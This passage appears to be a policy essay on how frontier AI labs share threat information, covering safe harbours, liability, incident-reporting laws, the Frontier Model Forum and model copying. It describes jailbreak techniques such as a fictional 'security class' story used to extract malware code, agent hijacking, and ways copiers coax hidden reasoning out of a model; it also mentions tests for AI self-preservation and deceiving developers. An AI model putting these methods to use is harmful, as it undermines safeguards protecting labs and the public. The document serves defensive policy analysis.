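The filing requests safe harbours (rules that protect defined conduct from liability) and proposes two criteria for them. The collaboration must be of a kind that overwhelmingly helps competition, and the participants must not be firms with market power in a highly concentrated industry. The filing suggests measuring concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. Four companies with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent would score 2,600. The agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so those four could not use the safe harbour. That wouldn't make their collaboration illegal, but a court would judge it under the rule of reason.

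Andreessen Horowitz is an interested party, because its investments gain if start-ups get legal protection that their largest rivals don't. It does support some pooling, and wants a safe harbour for sharing information about misuse, including ways around safety measures, patterns of abuse and how well countermeasures work. It writes that legal uncertainty currently discourages such exchanges. But the firm's two criteria conflict here. The leading labs handle much of the traffic in which misuse would show up, and they are also the companies most likely to fail the market-power test, so a safe harbour that covered only small firms would protect the exchanges with the least information about misuse.

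Governments can reduce the burden on small firms by setting a threshold, but firms still face that burden when they grow past it. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 and describes its audits and pre-release tests as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches when it tries to enter the frontier tier. How much this burden matters depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for the tests, and OpenAI's proposal leaves both open.

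Open-weight developers have a different complaint, that a standard requiring monitoring or account bans would amount to a ban on publishing the model. A fairer standard could require developers to test what the model can do once someone has removed its refusals. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger level. Open-weight developers can meet a requirement like that, though small ones may lack the expertise and computing power for the retraining.

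### Liability and customers as a substitute for agreements

If a careless lab has to pay for the harm it causes and also loses customers, it already has a reason to test. In the game between two labs described earlier, damages awarded by a court would work as well as a fine. Rivals don't have to meet, and officials don't have to know which safeguards work. Each lab can choose the cheapest way to avoid harm.

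Relying on liability to make each lab manage its own risks works least well for the largest harms. Suppose a lab worth $200 billion faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the lab can never pay more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $200 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only a tenth of what prevention is worth to society. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to a catastrophe, so that a lab pays for the risk before the worst happens. He would also require labs to carry insurance. Judges or legislators would probably need to change existing law to make both changes, so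 even this version of separate action depends on government.

Liability also depends on victims being able to show which model caused the damage. A malware victim may never learn that the malware's author used an AI model, let alone which lab's model it was.

Customers can reward labs for preventing harms that would fall on the customers themselves. A company choosing a model for its AI agents can look up published attack rates, and gaps like those in the prompt injection contest are large enough to affect its choice. But customers have little reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, and some, including attackers, will prefer a model that refuses less.

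The case for separate action therefore differs less from the case for pooling than its supporters sometimes suggest. Their objections apply most strongly to shared filters and to standards written by market leaders. They give little reason to oppose one lab warning another about an attacker, which even Andreessen Horowitz wants to protect.

### Why some want legal duties instead

A voluntary scheme covers only the companies that choose to join, which may not be the ones that need it most. Members can also leave or rewrite their promises. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for dangerous capabilities, says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions for doing so include announcing the change publicly and first judging that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. In February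 2026, *TIME* reported that Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safety measures ready. Pressure from rivals makes both decisions understandable, but a promise that depends on what rivals do protects the public least when competition is most intense.

In September 2026, several well-known figures argued for duties set by government. Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026) quotes the Microsoft co-founder as saying that "no one thinks self-regulation is enough". Gates wanted politicians and law enforcement to help design compulsory safeguards and monitoring.

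Nick Clegg, formerly Meta's president of global affairs and now a partner at an investment firm, said that "marking your own homework" could not go on at AI labs for another 10 or 20 years. According to Constantin (2026), in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*, his reason was mainly political. He pointed to a public backlash that had led to data centre projects being cancelled, and expected it to get worse without basic standards of transparency, testing and accountability for everyone. He didn't think these standards necessarily had to include testing before release. Although he opposed self-regulation, he was also scathing about the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed before ChatGPT existed and legislators then patched to cover it.

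In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups went further, asking for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They accepted that the labs' recent transparency promises were progress, but argued that the companies decide how far those promises go. They also asked Congress to set minimum standards and let states require more.

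The US government has so far relied mostly on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord contained four commitments and no dates. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

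The deadlines were set about nine weeks later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

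Both sides can cite the accord as evidence. The White House got audit promises from six competitors without a new law, including SpaceXAI, which had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum. But Amazon and Microsoft, both Forum members, are not among the six, and the pledges are voluntary, so a company that misses the December deadline will face embarrassment but no fine.

### What the law already requires

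Several governments have gone beyond promises and set legal duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on making developers publish and follow safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and control severe risks. The table covers the duties to report incidents and submit to audits. Its New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and its Illinois details come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

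| Law | Main duty | Deadline | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents to the state | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
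| Illinois, SB 315 | Hire an independent auditor | Every year | Audits from 2028 |

California's law sets two deadlines for reporting incidents, and the shorter one applies when an incident threatens death or serious injury, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

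The EU's reporting duty applies to general-purpose models that the AI Act classes as carrying "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. The Act gives no deadline in days, but the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies may sign to help show that they comply, does. A signatory must send a first report within two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious breach of cybersecurity, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance in some other way. The duty in the Act still applies to it, whereas an industry scheme places no duty on a company that declines to join.

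The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under the EU code, a lab must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) within five days. California's law covers such a theft only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Its other reportable incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Neither of the Anthropic cases from 2025 would obviously have qualified, so a lab that caught and banned a criminal using its model against 17 organisations might not have to report it to California.

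Another objection, made in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), is that California has no systematic way to verify that companies follow their own published frameworks, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, are more hopeful. They describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the risks are still uncertain, in which companies design and disclose their own precautions and government bodies check the claims. But they agree that California must strengthen its capacity for assessment and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

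Illinois's audits will address part of the criticism, but not until 2028. An audit's usefulness also depends on the standard the auditor applies. Khan points out that the audits in OpenAI's federal proposal would test whether a lab had followed its own framework. An auditor could give a clean report to a company that followed a weak framework, and would not have to check whether the company's public reports left out something important.

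### Federal bills and the problem of capacity

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills were the leading proposals on 4 December 2026, apart from a separate antitrust proposal. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It is the only one of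 the three that would directly address the pace of development, by letting officials limit how fast capabilities grow, and the only one with bipartisan support, from one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Passage is far from certain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

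A law also needs people able to carry it out. OpenAI's proposal would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test each frontier model before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan concludes that such a rule would bind developers only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. The proposal also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although several duties depend on the term, and there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI systems' progress in improving themselves. As a precedent, Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the government had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

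Filling these gaps depends on the labs, which have the models, the methods and many of the experts. OpenAI proposed that CAISI develop its tests together with the companies. Khan warns that a body which keeps updating its own standards is open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. The objection to industry-written standards therefore still applies when a government office is involved. Khan suggests reducing the dependence through government-run assessments, which might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors because there are only about five frontier labs to examine.

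Legal duties answer the most damaging objections to voluntary pooling. Rivals who obey the same statute have made no agreement with each other, and a lab can't opt out because its competitor has. But legal duties work only within a government's reach. SB 53 can bind a developer that does business in California, but it is hard to enforce against one in Shenzhen that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download.

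### Whether reports reach other labs

Suppose a lab finds that a fault in its training set-up led a model to deceive its developers, and reports this to California within the 15-day deadline. Other labs may be using the same set-up, but they probably still don't know about the fault.

SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not with other developers. Before sharing a report, officials must strongly consider trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law. Lawmakers had good reason for this caution, since a detailed account of a fault can help an attacker, and a lab would write less candidly if its rivals could read its reports. The EU's AI Act also imposes a duty of confidentiality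 on officials.

Other labs will get a yearly digest from California. From 2027, according to the security company ObjectSecurity, the state must publish anonymised and aggregated summaries of incident reports. An incident reported in January 2026 could therefore first appear in public about a year later, as part of a total. By then, at the rate METR measured, AI systems would be completing tasks eight times as long. A lab might learn from a total that such faults are becoming more common, but not which training set-up to avoid.

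*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed that developers disclose safety-critical information to government and to other developers, who would each decide how to respond. None of the reporting duties in the table requires disclosure to other developers, so a lab that wants its rivals to fix the same fault quickly has to tell them itself.

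## How threat information passes between labs today

A lab that wants to warn its rivals about an attacker has to turn its internal logs into information that another company can lawfully receive and act on. Labs share some warnings through public reports and personal contacts. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) runs the main private channel among US labs, and outsiders know much more about the channel's rules than about its results.

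### From detection to use

Suppose Lab A's monitoring flags an account whose user has spent two days asking for parts of a password-stealing program. The user presents each request as part of the same fictional story about a security class, which gets the model to answer questions it should refuse. An analyst reads the conversations, decides they show misuse and closes the account.

Before warning Lab B, the analyst has to take customer data and trade secrets out of the file:

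| In Lab A's file | What Lab B receives |
| --- | --- |
| The user's name and payment card | Nothing |
| The email address used to sign up | A code that Lab B can match against its own accounts |
| Network addresses and times | The same details, unchanged |
| The fictional story | The text, without the harmful requests |
| The model's answers | One line on what the user was trying to build |
| Settings of the filter that failed | Nothing |

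Lab A then decides who may see the warning. Security teams commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that runs from red (named recipients only) through amber (people in the recipient's organisation who need to know) and green (the wider security community) to clear (anyone). A working jailbreak would probably be labelled red or amber, because a public warning could reach attackers before the other labs had fixed their models.

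Lab B searches its records for the code and the network addresses, and tries the story on its own models. A match alone shouldn't lead to a ban, since Lab A may have misjudged the user and a whole university can share one network address. Lab B reviews the matching account's activity and makes its own decision. If the story works on its models too, Lab B can add it and a few hundred variations to its filter's training examples.

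Lab B should also tell Lab A what it found, because Lab A has no other way to learn whether the user moved or whether the warning was useful. Lab B can easily skip this step, since it already has what it needs. After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic might have learned from such a reply whether the group had switched to another company's model.

Cybersecurity companies have shared threat information for years. Brown (2026), in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*, writes that his firm, Trinity Cyber, sends several thousand technical traces of attacks each week to the Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit through which security vendors pool such data. It also receives other members' traces and sees their research before publication. Software can match network addresses at that volume, but jailbreaks take more human work because somebody has to judge whether the model's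 answer was dangerous.

### Hashing

The code that replaces the email address is a hash, which a fixed formula computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody can run the formula backwards to recover the data. Here are the first eight characters that a widely used formula, SHA-256, gives for two short texts:

| Text | Start of its hash |
| --- | --- |
| hello world, in Lab A's records | b94d27b9 |
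| hello world, in Lab B's records | b94d27b9 |
| Hello World, in Lab B's records | a591a6d4 |

Hashes let the labs discover that they hold the same text without showing it to each other. But a difference of two capital letters changed the hash completely. If the user in the example writes "security course" instead of "security class", the hash changes and Lab B finds no match. Hashes therefore work well for things that attackers reuse exactly, such as an email address or a malicious file, but badly for prompts.

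Hashes also protect some data only weakly. The older and still common type of network address has only about 4.3 billion possible values. A modern graphics card can hash all of them in seconds, so anyone who receives the hash of an address can find the original by trying every one. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that hashing does not make data anonymous. Labs can mix a shared secret key into the formula, which prevents outsiders from recovering addresses this way, but other labs that hold the key still can.

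To catch reworded prompts, labs could instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two versions of the security-class story would have similar embeddings. But embeddings can reveal the text. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, reconstructed 92 per cent of short passages exactly from their embeddings alone. So for jailbreaks, it is often simpler to send the prompt itself under a confidentiality agreement.

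### The FMF's agreement

The FMF has such an agreement. Its staff spent about a year working out the scope and the legal protections with members' experts and lawyers, and all the members had signed by March 2025. The agreement is voluntary, so a member that finds a jailbreak may keep it to itself. It covers three categories of information:

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
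| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks; data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from |
| Threats | Attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it | Suspected attackers, methods of attack, technical traces |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm to society on a large scale | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, advanced hacking, autonomous action by a model |

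A capability of concern need not involve an attacker. If a lab finds that its new model can plan a break-in from start to finish, its rivals may want to run the same test on their own models. The agreement is otherwise narrow in scope. A lab that catches a ring of romance scammers using its model would probably have nothing to report, because the scammers neither attacked the model nor threatened harm on that scale.

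The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, such as improving filters, designing tests and creating training examples that close a known safety gap. A recipient may not use a rival's finding to make its own products more capable. That rule is easier to enforce for a list of network addresses than for a capability finding, because an engineer who learns that a rival's model has become good at hacking, and roughly how, can't forget it when returning to other work.

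To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company needs the expertise and resources to build frontier models or deploy them at scale, a documented record of safety work, and a clear intention to contribute, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Requiring a safety record makes it easier for members to trust each other with working jailbreaks, but it can exclude a lab with poor safeguards, whose models an attacker would try first. The board has six seats, one for an executive from each member. The organisation is small, with revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year.

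The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the channel to write guidance and build test data for dual-use prompts in biology and hacking, which are requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. Some of this work is too sensitive to publish. The FMF planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and to set up further channels with governments where needed. Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* reports that OpenAI has confirmed it also shares information about adversarial distillation through the FMF.

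The progress update contains no figures. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has not published how many signals its members exchanged, how many each sent, how long recipants took to fix a weakness, or how many warnings turned out to be wrong. In May 2026 it wrote that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it didn't describe any. Its *Publications* page, which listed work up to the end of July 2026, showed no later report on results.

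An outsider can't tell from these statements how much useful information the channel carries. They would be true if it carried 500 jailbreaks a month, each fixed within a day, which would be strong evidence for pooling. They would also be true if it carried ten a year, most of which the recipients had already seen on social media, and that would be close to worthless as evidence.

The number of attacks prevented would be hard to calculate even with full access, because Lab B might have caught the attacker without Lab A's warning. A more practical measure is the share of warnings that contained new information for the recipient. Each lab could calculate this share by checking whether it had flagged the account or blocked the jailbreak before the warning arrived.

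### When the warning also reaches the government

In June 2026 one FMF member found a weakness in another member's model, and the consequences went well beyond a repaired filter. Researchers at Amazon used a series of prompts to get Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, to produce information useful for cyberattacks. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials. It was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests.

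On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter. The filter blocks requests like Amazon's but also rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

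Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company argued that the jailbreak was fairly simple, that other models could do the same things, and that the finding revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, received Amazon's report from Anthropic but judged the research for herself. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report.

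Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so an attempt to damage a rival isn't the obvious explanation. Still, other labs will have noticed that a fellow member's finding was followed by more than two weeks of lost sales. The FMF's rules on permitted uses apply to information a company receives from another member, so they don't stop a company from telling the government about something it found itself, and many people would object if they did. A lab that fears being reported to the government may be less willing to give its rivals' researchers early access to a model.

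Part of the dispute arose because the companies and the government had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak is. After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks, developed with its partners in Project Glasswing. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four things and add up the results:

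- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have
- how many different tasks or targets it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

They can raise the final level if the sum seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

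If a jailbreak gives an attacker no gain over existing tools, it is rated CJS-0 and scoring stops. Anthropic had made much the same argument about Amazon's finding, so the scale adopts the company's position in the dispute. It still makes sense to measure what an attacker gains, and a developer that wrote the rule in its own favour would have to show that other models could do the same. But the result depends on who does the scoring. Adam Gleave, who leads the testing organisation FAR.AI, and his co-authors write that labs listen to outside reports but dispute their severity and set their own timetables for fixes (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*).

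In November 2026 the FMF proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank flaws in ordinary software, and it grades jailbreaks by the capability gained, their scope and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). If labs adopt it, a recipient could sort warnings by rating before reading any of them closely.

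### Government and sector channels

Many developers also have voluntary arrangements with CAISI, the federal testing centre. Its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) cites newspaper coverage of similar deals in May 2026 with Google, Microsoft and Musk's AI company. CAISI also leads a taskforce on testing for national security risks that drew on more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

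This route has produced at least one public result. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a method for hijacking agents could get past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. But each agreement is between the government and a single lab, so another company whose agent has the same weakness learns about it only if CAISI or OpenAI decides to share it.

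Banks, hospitals and power companies exchange warnings through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), non-profits that collect reports from companies in one industry and pass them to the others. Rivals often belong to the same ISAC. In May 2026, eight large US communications companies, including AT&T and Verizon, founded the C2 ISAC, according to BriefGlance's *Telecom Giants Unite, Form C2 ISAC to Fight AI-Powered Cyber Threats* (2026).

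President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to establish an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), as Cybersecurity Dive reports. In February 2026, the head of cybersecurity at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" about the center and knew of no completion date (Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026)). A private organisation at the Kennedy Space Center had already launched its own AI-ISAC, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

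Some people in the field doubt that a new centre is needed. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, argues for using existing bodies in its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Meserole, the FMF's executive director, told Congress in June 2026 that building on trusted relationships would be faster than setting up institutions from scratch. Both organisations run channels that a new centre might compete with. They have a point about speed, though, since the FMF had been operating for nearly a year when the AI-ISAC was still under discussion.

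The most active federal scheme is Gold Eagle, which the White House launched in July 2026 so that AI developers and operators of essential services could share flaws that AI systems have found in ordinary software. One aim is to avoid duplicated work, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). A lab would use Gold Eagle to report a flaw in a hospital's records system, but it has no obvious role in handling a new jailbreak. It coordinates repairs but can't order companies to make them. At launch, the White House had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism,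 major challenges* (2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first.

In August an industry group linked to Nvidia announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). In October Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA, which had published a playbook for voluntary sharing about AI security in January 2025, was not included (Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A lab with an urgent warning might now be unsure which office to contact.

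Public catalogues of attacks give labs a common way to refer to them. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains one called ATLAS. It assigns each known method of attacking an AI system a number and a description, and links it to real cases and possible defences. Jailbreaking a language model, for instance, is AML.T0054. But ATLAS describes general methods and is open to everyone, including attackers, so labs can't safely use it to share a working jailbreak that nobody has fixed yet. In October 2024 MITRE added a scheme through which organisations can exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents.

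### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual external safeguards switched off. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They published their results at the same time in August.

The tests used simulated situations. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* lists the behaviours tested, including self-preservation, support for misuse, and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often and sometimes gave detailed instructions for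 making drugs.

According to VentureBeat, both companies found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models. OpenAI's tests also found that the two companies' models handled uncertainty differently. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and got more wrong.

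The models that Anthropic and OpenAI tested in their exercise are long out of date, and the exercise now matters mainly as a method. An ordinary signal between labs covers one account or one prompt, but here each company ran tests it had developed over years on the other's models. It is unclear from the published findings whether this uncovered anything important that the developer's own staff had missed. The results came out about three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, when customers were already moving to a model that Anthropic had not tested.

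The exercise depended on each company's permission. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI's technical staff had broken Anthropic's terms of service, but promised to keep access open for safety testing. The two labs could evidently continue safety work during a commercial dispute, at least for a while.

### The older example of online platforms

Social media companies share a database of hashes of terrorist material, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced in December 2016 and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism now runs. When one company finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash. The others compare new uploads with the list, and each decides under its own rules whether to remove a match.

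These companies use perceptual hashes, which stay the same or nearly the same after small changes to a picture. A toy version gives each part of a picture a 1 if it is brighter than the picture's average and a 0 if it isn't. A picture with two rows of two parts, with brightness 200 and 180 in the top row and 40 and 60 in the bottom row, has an average of 120, so its code is 1100. Brightening the whole picture by 20 raises the average to 140 and leaves the code unchanged, but turning the picture upside down changes the code to 0011. Real formulas are far more elaborate, and people still find edits that defeat them.

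The hardest test of the shared database came in March 2019, when a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast, according to Facebook. In the next 24 hours the company removed 1.5 million copies, 1.2 million of them during upload, so about 300,000, or one in five, appeared on the site before they were removed. Facebook added hashes of more than 800 visibly different versions to the database. These figures cover only the copies Facebook found on its own site, not those that other platforms caught using its hashes.

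Matching jailbreaks automatically is likely to be harder than matching videos. Editing a video takes some effort and the result still has to look like the original, while a language model can reword a prompt a thousand times in minutes.

Critics of the database worry more about wrongful removals than about missed content. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020) that such arrangements concentrate power over speech without accountability. If one company wrongly labels a news report or a recording of a war crime as propaganda, the others may remove it too, and the person who posted it may never learn why. Outside researchers can't inspect the full database to see how often this happens. A list of suspicious AI users would create the same danger. A security researcher whom one lab mistakes for a criminal could lose access to several labs' models in a week,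 so Lab B has good reason to check its own records before it bans anyone.

Lantern, a newer programme, covers accounts as well as files, which makes it more like the labs' problem. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched it in November 2023 to fight child sexual abuse online. An abuser may approach a child in a game and then move the conversation to a private messaging service, so each company sees only part of what happened. Lantern's members share email addresses, usernames, web links and other signals. During the pilot, Meta used links from the storage company MEGA to remove more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts.

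In its yearly report for 2024, the Tech Coalition counted about 296,000 new signals and action against about 102,000 accounts. Those totals don't show how many accounts the companies would have caught anyway, or how many they penalised by mistake. Lantern's task is also easier in one respect than sharing threats between AI labs, because the law defines child abuse material and companies rarely disagree about whether an image is illegal. Amazon and Anthropic, by contrast, couldn't agree on whether a jailbreak was serious.

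Even so, the totals give outsiders some idea of the programme's size, and the Tech Coalition released them without identifying any user. With only six members, the FMF may worry that readers would guess whose model had the flaws. A yearly count of flaws across all six, with the typical time to a fix, would reveal very little about any one member.

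## Model copying as a test of pooled detection

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) doesn't publish how many warnings its members exchange, but some members have published figures on one threat the warnings cover, adversarial distillation. Since February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have accused named Chinese companies of it, and Anthropic has given dates and numbers of requests. This is the best-documented case of rival labs joining against a common threat, so it is the closest thing to a public test of whether pooled detection works.

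### How one model learns from another

Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Suppose someone asks the teacher how to start solving 3x + 5 = 20, and it answers "Subtract 5 from both sides". Before training, the student gives the first word, "Subtract", a probability of 10 per cent. The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, or 2.3. The training program adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this error, which falls to 0.1 if the probability rises to 90 per cent. The program does this for every word of every answer, until the student answers new questions much as the teacher would.

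Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. They can train the new model on the probabilities the original assigned to every possible next word, so it learns a lot from each example. An outsider usually sees only the finished answer and so needs more examples, though the number can still be modest. In 2023, in an early demonstration of the method, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model.

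Finished answers also leave out most of the teacher's reasoning, which labs usually hide or summarise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* describes ways around this. A copier can ask the teacher to write out its reasoning step by step, or give it a flawed chain of reasoning to correct. It can also have the teacher grade the student's answers and explain the marks. The student can then go beyond imitation by trying many answers to a problem and learning to favour those that the teacher marks highly.

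Safeguards may not pass to the student in the same way. A lab's filters and account bans are separate from the model, so training on the model's answers doesn't copy them. Refusals come from the model, but a student learns them only if its training examples include some. A copier who asks 100,000 programming questions will see few refusals and can delete those from the training data. If the student's developer publishes its weights, anyone can retrain it to refuse less often.

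The Frontier Model Forum writes that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn little, if any, of the original model's safety training. It offers no experiments to support this. A distilled model's developer can also add safety training, so how dangerous the model is depends partly on who made it.

### The February 2026 disclosures

Google and OpenAI both warned of model copying on 12 February. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The prompts told the model to think in the user's language, and Google concluded from their range that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the attack in real time. Google attributed such attempts to researchers and private companies around the world,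 and did not single out China.

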